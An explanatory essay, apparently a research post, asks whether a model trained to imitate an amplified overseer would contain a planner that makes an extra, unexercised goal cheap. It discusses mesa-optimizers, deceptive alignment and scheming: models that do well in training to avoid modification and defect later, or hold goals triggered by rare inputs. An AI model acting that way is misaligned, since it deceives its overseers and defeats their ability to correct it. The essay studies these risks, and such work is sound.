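# Does a Planner Learned by Imitation Make Extra Goals Cheap?

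## How a model learns to imitate an amplified overseer, and what an unexercised goal is

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model on questions too hard for one person to answer or grade. A person answers each question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model is then trained to give the person's final answer directly. The person and the copies together are the *amplified overseer*. The model that learns from the overseer is the *imitator*, and the training step that turns the slow, assisted procedure into one fast model is *distillation*.

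How the imitator reproduces the overseer's plans matters for safety. Many of the questions require planning, and an overseer who plans well has to compare alternatives at some point. If the imitator reproduces those plans by running its own planner, it might need very little extra to use that planner for a different goal, even one that never showed in any answer during training. If it relies on learned rules of thumb instead, it has no planner to reuse, and a planner that existed only for the extra goal would take up capacity without helping it imitate the overseer.

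### One round of amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks "beyond human scale", such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. A model that copies human verdicts on such designs inherits the limits of human judgment. If a model learns from how the systems turn out, each data point takes ten years to collect. With the proposed method, the person only has to split the question into easier ones, delegate those, and combine the answers.

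Suppose the person plans routes for a delivery company with two depots, East and West, and has to decide in what order one van should visit forty addresses. In amplification, they put each sub-question to a separate copy of the current model. They ask which addresses are close together and which roads are closed that morning. They also ask when the van would finish if it started with the riverside streets, and when it would finish if it started at the hospital. The person then reads the answers, rejects the slower plan and writes down the final order.

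For distillation, the original question and the final order become one training example, without the sub-questions. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it outputs the overseer's order when given only the question. In the next round, the person works with copies of this improved model, so they can delegate harder sub-questions and reach better answers, which the model then learns.

In practice the person would be a bottleneck, so Christiano and colleagues added a stand-in. Four processes run in parallel:

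- The overseer answers sampled questions, asking a fixed number of sub-questions for each, and the system records every decision the person makes.
- A second model learns from these records to predict the person's decisions, meaning which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the answers.
- That second model takes the person's place and, together with copies of the main model, produces question-answer pairs in bulk.
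- The main model trains on those pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

At the start, the copies answer at random, so the overseer performs no better than the person alone. The model first learns the easy answers that the person can give unaided, and improves from there. The person does not need to divide the work efficiently, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from.

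The small 2018 experiments covered five algorithmic tasks and used a hand-written program in place of the person because, OpenAI explained, using a human would have introduced complications. One task is close to the delivery example. The model receives a graph with 64 points and 128 one-way links and has to give the distance from one point to another. The program first checks whether the two points are adjacent. If they are not, it gets the first step on the path from one copy and the remaining distance from another, then adds one. To choose a first step, it compares two candidates and keeps the closer one. The model learned all five tasks at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the true answers, and used about twice the computation per question. The shortest-path task took 24,000 calls to the program, whereas supervised learning on these tasks required tens of millions of correct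 examples. So the loop can work when good decompositions exist. The experiments did not test whether people can supply them for messy real questions, as the paper acknowledges.

The idealised end point of the process is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of assistants, each of whom answers exactly as that person would with assistants of the same kind, and so on without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time, so any real imitator is an approximation.

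The version of amplification discussed here is what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, which repeatedly trains a model *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), the person assisted by *M*. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the overseer and train the model to maximise it. Training would then favour answers that score well over answers that match the overseer's, so an argument about what imitation requires does not carry over to that case without further work.

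### Search in the tree and search in the weights

When the overseer compares two routes, the sub-questions record the comparison. Anyone can read them and see that the person considered a riverside start and a hospital start and chose between them by finishing time. If the person were steering vans towards the East depot, a sub-question about the depot would probably appear, or the final choice would not follow from the sub-answers.

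This visibility is limited because each training round performs only one step of decomposition. The record for one question is therefore one layer deep, and the answers below it come from copies of a model whose own workings nobody has written down. Only HCH lays out the whole decomposition tree.

The imitator leaves no such record. It takes in forty addresses and puts out an order. Christiano and colleagues say that the decomposition "is discarded as an artifact of training", and that the model may learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving the parts separately is often much less efficient. In none of their five tasks would it have been efficient to run the decomposition directly as a recursive algorithm. The imitator has to use less computation than the tree, but it could do that with a compact search or with no search. Either way,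 the computation is in the weights, and the imitation loss can't distinguish the two because it measures only how far the imitator's answer is from the overseer's.

Hubinger pairs imitative amplification with inspections for this reason. Whenever the imitation target changes, the overseer uses transparency tools and adversarial attacks to check the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. The overseer is then at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate. The model may still become stronger than its targets if it compresses what they do, and Hubinger thinks the method needs this compression to be practical to run. Even a stronger overseer might miss something the model conceals, depending largely on how good the tools are.

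### Mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for a planner inside a trained model. The *base optimizer* is the learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to score well on a *base objective*. In the delivery case, the base objective is closeness to the overseer's answer. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned model that itself optimizes, searching possible outputs or plans for ones that rate highly by an objective represented inside it. That inner objective is the *mesa-objective*.

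On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but optimizes nothing; the person who designed it was the optimizer. Similarly, a model that outputs short routes may or may not be minimizing anything when it runs.

No programmer writes the mesa-objective. Training selects models by their outputs, so any inner objective that yields good outputs on the training questions can survive, including one that would yield bad outputs elsewhere. *Deceptive alignment* is an extreme case of this mismatch. The model has an objective of its own, represents the base objective as a fact about its situation, and scores well on the base objective only as a means, because a poor score would lead training to modify it. Hubinger and colleagues give three necessary conditions:

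- the model's objective extends across parameter updates, so that later results count for it;
- the model can represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is;
- the model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the incentive with a robot on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. There are five episodes, and training updates the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. The example makes the strong assumption that the robot knows all these facts, and the paper, published in 2019, presented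 deceptive alignment as hypothetical.

### A goal that never changes an answer

In the delivery company example, the imitator now handles van routes and many other planning questions, such as staff rosters, warehouse layouts and the order of jobs in a repair shop. Suppose it also has an extra goal, which the overseer doesn't share, to favour routes through the East depot. Suppose too that on every training question it gave the same answer it would have given without that goal.

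That makes the goal *unexercised*. But if two routes were equally fast and the imitator favoured the one through East, the goal would have changed an output and would count as exercised, even if nobody noticed. Training can also act on this preference, because an overseer who chooses between equal routes in some other way will sometimes give a different answer from the imitator's.

A model can hold an unexercised goal in two quite different ways. In one, the goal is *dormant*, meaning that it is stored but takes no part in the computation on training inputs. The weights encode the preference for East and a connection through which it could affect route planning, but that connection stays off on every training question. It might turn on only for a customer code that no training question contained. If the goal were removed, the imitator would produce each training answer by the same steps.

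A *consulted* goal is part of the computation every time. Given forty addresses, the model works out whether a detour through East would serve the goal this time, finds that it would not (say, because training would correct the deviation), and gives the overseer's order. On the next question it repeats the reasoning and reaches the same conclusion. The informal post *Open question* describes a predictor like this, which does some complex reasoning to answer "Should I predict well?" The post suggests that a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and go straight to "yes", and that it would predict equally well and could never decide otherwise. The post offers this as an intuition about the smallest circuit that solves a problem and leaves the proof open. It also cautions that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly prefer simplicity, so they do not select for computational efficiency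 alone.

Deceptive alignment requires a consulted goal. A deceptively aligned imitator matches the overseer *because* doing so serves its other objective, so it has to use that objective to arrive at its answers. A model with a dormant goal about the depot imitates well for reasons unrelated to that goal, so it isn't deceptively aligned during training, though it could still send every van through East once something activated the goal. A dormant goal takes up only storage, while a consulted goal also takes up computation on every question.

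### The two positions

On one view, a model that learns to imitate the overseer well needs little additional machinery to have an extra goal. The overseer answers planning questions of every kind, and learning a separate trick for each would be hard, so training will tend to find general planning machinery that accepts a goal as input. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about models that have to predict people. Because people often optimize, such a model has to reason about optimization, and it can probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. The delivery imitator already represents depots, roads and vans for its ordinary work. A preference for East then requires little more than a reference to something the model already represents, plus a way to feed it to the planner. As long as the goal doesn't change the model's answers in training, the imitation loss creates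 no pressure to remove it.

The opposing view is that there is no planner to reuse. According to *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, search takes computation and memory that could have been used to run a better policy, and a network trained within a fixed budget may well end up as a diffuse bundle of heuristics. Such an imitator would map addresses to a good order without comparing plans. Training would then have to build a planner that imitation does not need for one to be available for the East depot. Cohen and Hutter argue more generally, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that a goal-directed part of an imitation learner, along with its particular properties, can be expected to exist only to the extent that it is useful for prediction. A planner used only for the depot would not be useful for prediction, so training would tend to put its capacity to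 other use.

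## What counts as internal search and as a general-purpose planner

People who disagree about whether the imitator contains a planner also use the word "search" differently. Some mean examining many options and keeping the best, while others mean any procedure that can take in a goal and return a plan. The difference matters for the East depot because a procedure could compare thousands of routes but be able to rank them only by finishing time.

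### Three definitions

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a "mesa-optimizer" requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". A definition based only on narrowing many possibilities down to a few would cover too much. *Searching for Search*, notes written at the AI company Conjecture in 2022, gives the example of an image classifier, which reduces each of a huge variety of noisy pictures to a single label. That doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about inside a network.

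In their 2019 definition, Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but conceded in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search more narrowly, as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and then returns the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. Vendrov takes the idea from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which splits optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process, such as simulated annealing, can construct any option in its space, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, so only the final choice matters. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows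 a single path and can't go back to try another, so every adjustment matters.

Demski's missile might have a simple model of where its target is and use a formula to steer towards an objective represented in that model. It would still have no goal in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because applying a formula isn't searching. Demski doubts that it's obviously right to leave controllers out, since a controller could push hard towards a bad outcome without any internal selection, though it wouldn't get there by explicitly planning a betrayal.

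Selection and control can also each contain the other. A chess program is a controller in the game it is playing, where it can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by selecting from many imagined ones. A good search algorithm, in turn, has to control which option it evaluates next, because each evaluation uses computation. Demski considered whether the distinction is more between ways of analysing a system than between kinds of system, and ended the post still "somewhat confused".

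In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He thinks many people wrongly picture search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Their calendar is tight, so they look for a free slot before choosing a shop. Then they pick a shop near where they will be at that time, and move the trip towards the evening because frozen food has to go straight home. They have ruled out most possible trips without considering any of them in full.

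The commenter Leon Lang asked whether meeting each of these constraints usually involves babbling too. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine on a small subproblem, and that most of the work is reducing the big problem to small ones. Another commenter suggested the name "general-purpose planning", since the process takes in a goal and produces a plan. Wentworth preferred "search" because he wanted readers to think of the classic search algorithms, which he says don't look like babble and prune either.

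### How the definitions handle hard cases

A thermostat is Vendrov's standard example of something that doesn't search. It also fails the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, because it represents an objective, the temperature on the dial, but switches the heating on or off without going through any options. Wentworth's definition excludes it mainly because it is so narrow. Turning the dial gives it a new goal, but that goal can only be a room temperature.

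The route-finding algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") meets all three definitions. It builds routes outwards from the start, always extending the one with the smallest total of distance so far and estimated distance remaining, and it accepts any destination on the map. Vendrov calls it a central example of search and notes that such algorithms typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems.

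Gauss-Jordan elimination is harder to place. It solves a set of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them until each unknown stands alone. Since it computes the answer directly, Vendrov finds it "quite strange" to call it a search algorithm, and a plain reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes it too. But Vendrov thought Wentworth's definition would include it, and another commenter complained that even a lookup table would qualify. Wentworth replied that he excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. How wide a range of problems a method must solve is still a matter of judgment, since linear equations are common in engineering but most planning questions are not linear equations. Oliver Sourbut, who made the same objection about matrix inversion, would reserve "search" for algorithms that propose options and weigh them, even if their heuristics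 are so good that the first proposal is usually enough.

A neural network can also run a few steps of gradient descent each time it answers. Hubinger and colleagues mention Universal Planning Networks, whose designers built in such steps, as an example of a learned system that performs optimization. Vendrov counts ordinary gradient descent as search, but not five steps of it over a billion parameters, because the result then depends almost entirely on whatever set the starting point and the error signal. Wentworth counts gradient descent as search because it accepts a very broad class of objectives and returns a point that scores well, even though almost none of its efficiency comes from evaluating options directly. On his definition, whether the network can run its steps on different objectives would matter more than how many steps it runs.

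People who solve a problem by analogy are close to Wentworth's model case, because they can take on almost any goal. Vendrov calls the same reasoning "not very search-like", because a person might directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues treat humans as optimizers that evolution produced, but their definition, read strictly, may not cover us. A person can draw an analogy without searching through a space of options, and the brain may not store an explicit objective for scoring plans.

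The last case is a game-playing network without its tree search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has a policy network that suggests moves and a tree search that examines tens of thousands of positions to choose one. The network learns to predict the search's choice, much as the delivery imitator learns its answers from a slower procedure. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, cites a rating of 3055 for the related program AlphaGo Zero without tree search, higher than the ratings of the best human players. According to the post, the network might be simulating moves internally, or it might have heuristics that approximate a search.

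Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search. A commenter answered that it "definitely performs search", probably more clearly than any other system at the time. They later agreed that the dispute was probably about definitions. Vendrov then explained that by search he meant roughly behaving *as if* iterating over solutions, especially on inputs unlike the training data. This changed his criterion from what the network computes to how it behaves, so a network that evaluates no candidates could now count as searching. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a network searches depends only on the computation in its weights. AlphaZero's policy network seems not to meet Wentworth's definition even if it does look ahead, because it takes in a board position and never a goal.

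### Comparing candidates, taking a goal, working across domains

These verdicts differ because "search" runs together three properties that a system can have separately:

- It compares candidates, meaning that it generates several options and uses some score to choose among them.
- It takes the goal as an input, so the same machinery returns a different plan when it receives a different goal.
- It works across domains, so the same machinery can plan van routes, staff rosters and warehouse layouts.

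| System | Compares candidates | Takes the goal as an input | Works across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, a temperature | No |
| A* | Yes | Yes, a destination | Where the problem fits on a graph |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | Yes, a set of equations | Where the problem is linear |
| A few gradient steps in a network | Barely | Only if the objective can vary | Depends on the objectives it accepts |
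| Person reasoning by analogy | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Policy network without tree search | Unclear from its moves | No | No |
| Chess look-ahead with winning built in | Yes | No | No |

An extra goal can share a planner only if the planner takes goals as inputs. For example, a chess look-ahead search with winning built into it may examine thousands of positions per move, but someone who wanted it to keep its bishops, even if that meant losing, would have to change how it scores every position or build a second search.

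Changing the goal can be easy in a hand-written program. *Searching for Search* counts Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, as retargetable because its target is an evaluation function that a programmer can replace. A learned look-ahead might have no separate part to replace. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, information passes through each layer only once. If the look-ahead scores positions at several depths, the network therefore has to learn the scoring separately for each depth. A new goal would then require changing the scoring at every depth, unless they all get the goal from one shared source.

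A* also restricts the form of its input: it takes a destination, not a preference such as "favour routes through East". A dispatcher could get a similar effect by understating the lengths of roads near East, or by planning a route to East first and then onwards, but both require extra work outside the algorithm. *Searching for Search* says that nobody yet knows what form a target would take in a learned search, or how it would connect to the rest of the computation.

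If a planner works across domains, an extra goal can influence more kinds of decisions through one connection to it. Suppose the delivery imitator has a route planner that accepts any goal, but uses separate heuristics for rosters and repair jobs. The preference for East could then change van routes, but it couldn't put more drivers on shift at the East depot. If a single planner handled routes, rosters and repairs, one connection might be enough to change both the routes and the number of drivers on shift.

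### Where the argument can change its meaning

The argument that extra goals are easy to add has two steps: imitating a planner takes search, and that search can serve any goal. The second step requires machinery that takes goals as inputs. A loose definition of "search" supports the first step but gives no reason to expect such machinery. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that the definition of Hubinger and colleagues could be read to count sparse linear regression as search, along with a transformer's attention layers, because they scan many inputs and reweigh them. On that reading, every imitator built as a transformer searches, but nobody can give an attention layer a preference for the East depot and get a route back.

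Something similar happens in a toy model that Hubinger and colleagues use to show why varied tasks favour search. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on producing a search that adds $x$ bits to every task when the model runs, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then receives

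$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Without search, each task would receive $P/N$ bits, so search gains $x-f(x)/N$ bits per task. As $N$ grows, the $f(x)$ bits used to build the search matter less. This only works if one search serves all the tasks. The paper assumes this in a footnote, though only as an approximation, on the grounds that optimization is "a general algorithm that looks the same regardless of what environment" it works in. Its definition of an optimizer doesn't require the search to be this general. If routes, rosters and layouts each needed their own search, training would use $f(x)$ bits for each kind of task, and the gain per task would be $x-f(x)$ however varied the tasks were.

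Suppose a search adds 10 bits on each kind of task and takes 200 bits to build, and there are 100 kinds of task. A single search shared across all of them gains 8 bits per task, because each task's share of the 200 bits is only 2. A separate search for each task loses 190 bits per task, so training would do better without them. Variety in tasks therefore favours shared search, and the model gives no reason to expect a separate chess-style look-ahead for every domain.

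Even a shared search might not take goals as inputs. The imitator could plan routes, rosters and layouts with the same machinery and always aim at one fixed target, such as the answer the overseer would give. It would compare candidates and work across domains, but it would have no input for the preference for East. So even if the imitator searches, one still has to show that the target is separate from the machinery that pursues it before concluding that an extra goal is easy to add.

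People who doubt that the imitator has a planner can make the opposite mistake by treating an argument against search as an argument against any planner. Vendrov's argument that search wastes computation applies most strongly to a network that evaluates many complete plans. Wentworth's planner does little of that, so the network could lack search in Vendrov's sense and still have machinery that accepts a new goal. *Searching for Search* warns that a network might search over constraints instead of solutions. In chess, the constraints might be threats that any good move has to answer. A researcher who looked for half-finished routes inside the delivery imitator might therefore find none, even if the imitator had a planner that could take the East depot as a goal.

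## Why an extra goal could be almost free once a planner exists

If the delivery imitator already has a planner that accepts goals, it might need only a few thousand more parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) to plan for the East depot as well. The argument for this has five premises:

1. To imitate the overseer well on planning questions, the model has to search internally.
2. The overseer pursues different sub-goals on different questions, so the model's search takes a goal as an input.
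3. An extra goal can refer to a concept that the world model, meaning the network's internal representation of facts and concepts, already contains.
4. Apart from that reference, the model needs little else to use the goal.
5. Training tolerates components that cost little, even if they don't help.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that the extra goal requires only a small addition to the planner. Without premise 5, the goal could still disappear during training, because weight decay and similar pressures might remove even a small component that does nothing useful. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, since a network might reach the overseer's plans through learned heuristics, without searching.

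Premise 2 rests on the overseer's questions calling for different goals, such as the fastest route or the roster with the fewest drivers. The goal also changes within a single question. A planner with forty addresses might look for a good order through the riverside streets, then a good order around the hospital, and then the best way to join the two. If the same machinery solves all of these problems, it has to accept a new goal each time. Training on imitation alone would then favor a planner with a goal input, even without an extra goal.

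### Where the idea of reuse comes from

Hubinger and colleagues asked which kinds of task make a learned optimizer more likely. The idea that a model could reuse the machinery it needs for predicting people comes from their short passage on "human modeling". They suggest that predicting a person might even mean running something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". They extend the point to tasks that don't mention people, because if people produced the training data, a model of people gives a very good first guess about what it will contain.

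An imitator of an amplified overseer is a clear case, because it is trained to reproduce an answer that a person put together. To predict which order the person will write down, the imitator can work out which order finishes soonest. If the person plans well, predicting their plan takes nearly the same computation as making it, and that computation could produce a plan for East if it received a different goal. The overlap is smaller when the person plans badly. If the dispatcher always forgets about afternoon traffic, an accurate imitator has to leave it out too, and a planner with that mistake built in is less useful for any other goal.

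The passage supports only part of the argument. It is a hypothesis, without experimental support, about how a predictor could become an optimizer. It doesn't describe a predictor that keeps predicting accurately while also holding a second goal.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training might produce search because search can be compact. Listing every turn through one long, complicated maze takes a lot of information, but a program that can solve any maze may be quite short. So if training favours short programs, it might produce the general maze-solver even when the training data contain only one maze.

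### The marginal cost with and without a planner

The marginal cost of an extra goal is what it adds to a model that already imitates well. Counting only parameters, let $g$ be the size of the reference to the goal, $r$ the size of the rule for when to act on it, and $p$ the size of a planner. Then

$$C_{\text{planner exists}} = g + r, \qquad C_{\text{no planner}} = g + r + p.$$

In the second case, $p$ must include everything the planner uses that the imitator lacks, such as a way to predict how long a route will take.

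Suppose the imitator has a trillion parameters, a planner takes $10^9$, the reference takes 50 and the rule takes $10^4$. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the planner already exists, the goal adds 10,050 parameters, or about $10^{-8}$ of the model. If the planner has to be added too, the total is just over a billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many and about $10^{-3}$ of the model.

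Changing one invented number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Case | Share of model if a planner exists | Share if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | About 100,000 |
| Reference takes $10^6$, because the concept is missing | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | About 1,000 |
| Rule takes $10^9$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 2 |
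| Planner takes only $10^5$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | About 11 |

The size of the reference hardly affects how much an extra goal adds to the model. In the original case, the rule accounts for 99.5% of the addition, and even if the model had to build the concept from nothing, the addition would still be about a thousand times smaller with a planner than without one. The size of the rule matters much more. If the rule is as large as the planner, already having a planner only halves the addition.

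The last row poses a problem for both sides. The maze example makes search plausible by showing that it can be compact, but the more compact a planner is, the fewer parameters a model saves by already having one. An imitator made entirely of heuristics could add both a planner of $10^5$ parameters and the goal using about a ten-millionth of its capacity. Whether imitation produces a planner would then matter less for the parameter count, although running the planner would still take computation.

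### How large a reference to a concept might be

The figure of 50 parameters comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce "schemers", by which he means models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a very wide range of goals would motivate such a plan, so training could produce a model with an unusually simple goal, which would save parameters. Carlsmith estimated how many parameters this could save.

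He began with the cost of representing a concept at all. Carlsmith assumed that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. Dividing gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6,$$

so he put the most that "honesty" could take at around a million parameters, and called the estimate quite conservative. If a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model.

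Any capable model needs a concept of honesty, whatever its own goal is. What matters, then, is how many extra parameters it takes to aim at a concept the model already has. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese aesthetic of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi is arguably harder to learn, but he doubts that pursuing it takes many more parameters than pursuing pleasure once a model has learned both concepts. Training might be able to reuse the parameters that represent a concept to guide behaviour as well.

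He imagined a world model with $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$, any of which could become a goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so a reasonably efficient code needs at most 50 bits per label on average. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest possible goal over one with a label of average length saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

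Both estimates bound an average, and a particular concept can be well above it. In the first estimate, 10,000 concepts share $10^{10}$ parameters, so honesty could take half of them if the others averaged about 500,000 each. A concept's label can also be longer than average. Two bits are enough to label each of four concepts. But suppose the model uses the first concept half the time, the second a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth. Labels of one, two, three and three bits then reduce the average to 1.75 bits, but the two rare concepts now take three. "Favour routes through East" could easily be a rare concept. Carlsmith also warned against relying much on the picture of labels and pointers, because nobody knows that networks store goals this way.

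He was also comparing models that each have one goal, and asking how many fewer bits one choice of goal could need than another. An imitator with an extra goal keeps the goal of matching the overseer and stores a second one beside it. His 50 bits are a reasonable guess at the size of the second reference, but they don't measure the size of the rule, which made up most of the invented sum. He did note that deciding when to defect might need its own parameters.

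### Adding a goal and replacing one

If a planner takes goals as inputs, replacing its goal is easy. If the goal changes from "the order that finishes soonest" to "the order that passes East most often", the same planner can find the new order. But the imitator would then get its training questions wrong, and training would correct it. The extra goal can go unused during training only if the imitator keeps both goals and has some way of choosing between them.

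The rule for a dormant goal could be a simple detector for a certain customer code. A consulted goal needs much more, because the model has to reason about whether favouring East would be worthwhile. Carlsmith describes the equivalent in a schemer, which has to reason backwards from its long-term goal to the value of doing well in training, and also look out for chances to defect. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal.

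The rule also has to apply the preference for East only where the imitator sets the goal for the whole route. A planner that breaks problems into parts receives many goals while answering one question. If the preference affected a smaller step, such as finding which addresses are close together, it would only make the answer wrong. Since East is a preference and not a destination, something must also determine how many minutes of delay a stop there is worth.

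Even then, the planner may not be able to plan far enough ahead to pursue the goal. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), Evan Hubinger discussed a similar step, in which gradient descent turns a model's existing goals into long-term ones, and called it a "really short and simple modification". Robert Kirk objected in the comments that the world model and the planner must first be able to handle the long term. The delivery imitator might plan one day's routes very well but be unable to plan for the East depot's traffic over the next five years. A goal of that kind would require an extension to the planner, which $g + r$ does not include.

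### Whether networks have a separable goal at all

All of this assumes that a network's planner and goal are separable. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject that assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They call the part that would hold the goal a "goal slot" and argue that there is good reason to expect training not to produce one, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

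*Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren Millidge, 2023) describes a fully separated system as having a world model that predicts what actions will do, a reward function that ranks the results, and a planner that uses both. Any one part can be replaced without changing the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes a huge amount of computation, so practical systems do much of the work in advance and store the results as habits. Those habits depend on the goal the system was trained on, and they may serve another goal badly. For example, an imitator that has answered thousands of questions about finishing early may have learned to skip the East side of town before 9 a.m. That habit makes its ordinary answers quicker to compute, but it would get in the way if the goal were to favour East.

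Millidge's point also applies to the world model. A system trained for one purpose learns only what is useful for that purpose, so it might not have the concept that an extra goal refers to. This is much less of a problem for a goal involving the East depot than for an exotic one, because the imitator has to represent the depot to plan routes.

However, Millidge describes a trade-off between fully separating goals from planning and fully specializing, and he places both people and powerful deep learning systems in between. A model that does one task loses little by specializing. An imitator that has to plan routes, rosters, layouts and repairs has more use for flexible machinery, so I would expect it to separate goals from planning more than a route-planning network does. Belrose and Pope are right that training a network as a whole usually works better, but a network trained that way could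 still develop separate parts, just as evolution selected whole animals and still produced separate organs.

Even without complete separation, an extra goal could require little beyond the existing planner if the planner accepts a few kinds of goal and the preference for East is close to one of them. But if most of the planner's skill consists of habits tied to the overseer's usual goals, East would need habits of its own, and $r$ would have to include them. Experiments are needed to determine how far a learned planner can serve a second goal.

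Belrose and Pope have another objection, which would hold even if a network did have an explicit inner goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for plans for an operation, scores each one with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. A larger search would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than make the system scheme to avoid lawsuits. The system's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on how the classifier scores them.

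For the delivery company, a concept good enough to recognise routes through East may be a poor target for a planner. A hard search might return an absurd route that passes the depot gate thirty times. I think this is a strong objection to the idea that a simple reference to the concept is enough for competent, far-reaching pursuit of a goal. It is a weaker objection to a modest tilt in the planner's choices. If the planner compares a handful of sensible routes and picks the one that passes East, the concept only has to rank ordinary routes correctly, which it already does.

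Both objections rest on a view that Belrose and Pope call *goal reductionism*. On this view, a network learns a collection of heuristics that different situations activate, and describing it as having goals is a way of summarising the resulting behaviour. There would then be no separate goal component to measure. The idea of an unexercised goal would still make sense, because Belrose and Pope accept that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. An imitator that sends every van through East when it sees an unusual customer code meets that condition. But adding this goal would require adding the heuristics that produce the behaviour, and these might share very little with the ones the network uses for imitation.

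### A low cost does not explain why the goal would arise

If the extra goal adds only 10,050 parameters, a preference for the West depot, for red vans or for customers whose names begin with K would add the same number. About a million such goals would fit into 1% of a trillion-parameter model, but nobody expects to find a million of them. A goal that never changes an answer doesn't reduce the imitation loss, so something other than that loss has to explain why a model would have the goal.

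An experiment that Belrose and Pope describe shows that ordinary training can fail to produce something a network could easily contain. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers with an added loss term that rewarded them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and many had weights close to those that ordinary training found. In the case Belrose and Pope illustrate, the bad networks scored below 53% on new data, where chance is 50%, while the ordinary one scored 98.5%. Training reached the bad networks only with the added loss term. The comparison with an extra goal is imperfect, because the new data were ordinary examples, while an unexercised goal would show only on inputs unlike those in training.

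One reply is that any particular extra goal may be unlikely, but there are so many possible goals that the imitator could well end up with one of them. In a related argument, Carlsmith says that very many goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that performs well without scheming must have much more specific goals. He considers this one reason to take scheming seriously.

Belrose and Pope answer that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. Yet one network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, even though the functions that fit those problems and fail on most others outnumber the successful ones by a factor too large for standard software to compute. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have evolved. In both cases, the number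 of possibilities is irrelevant if the process doesn't choose among them at random.

Counting goals could still matter if the count gave each possibility a sensible weight. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting goals and favouring simple ones are equivalent. A program that begins "the goal is" and then takes the goal from the random bits that follow is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, because it doesn't have to specify a goal.

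A rough calculation shows what this means for an extra goal. Suppose that every additional bit of description halves a model's chance of being the one training finds. Real training needn't work this way, but it makes the sum easy. There are $2^{50}$ possible goals and each reference takes 50 bits, so taken together

$$2^{50} \times 2^{-(50+r)} = 2^{-r}.$$

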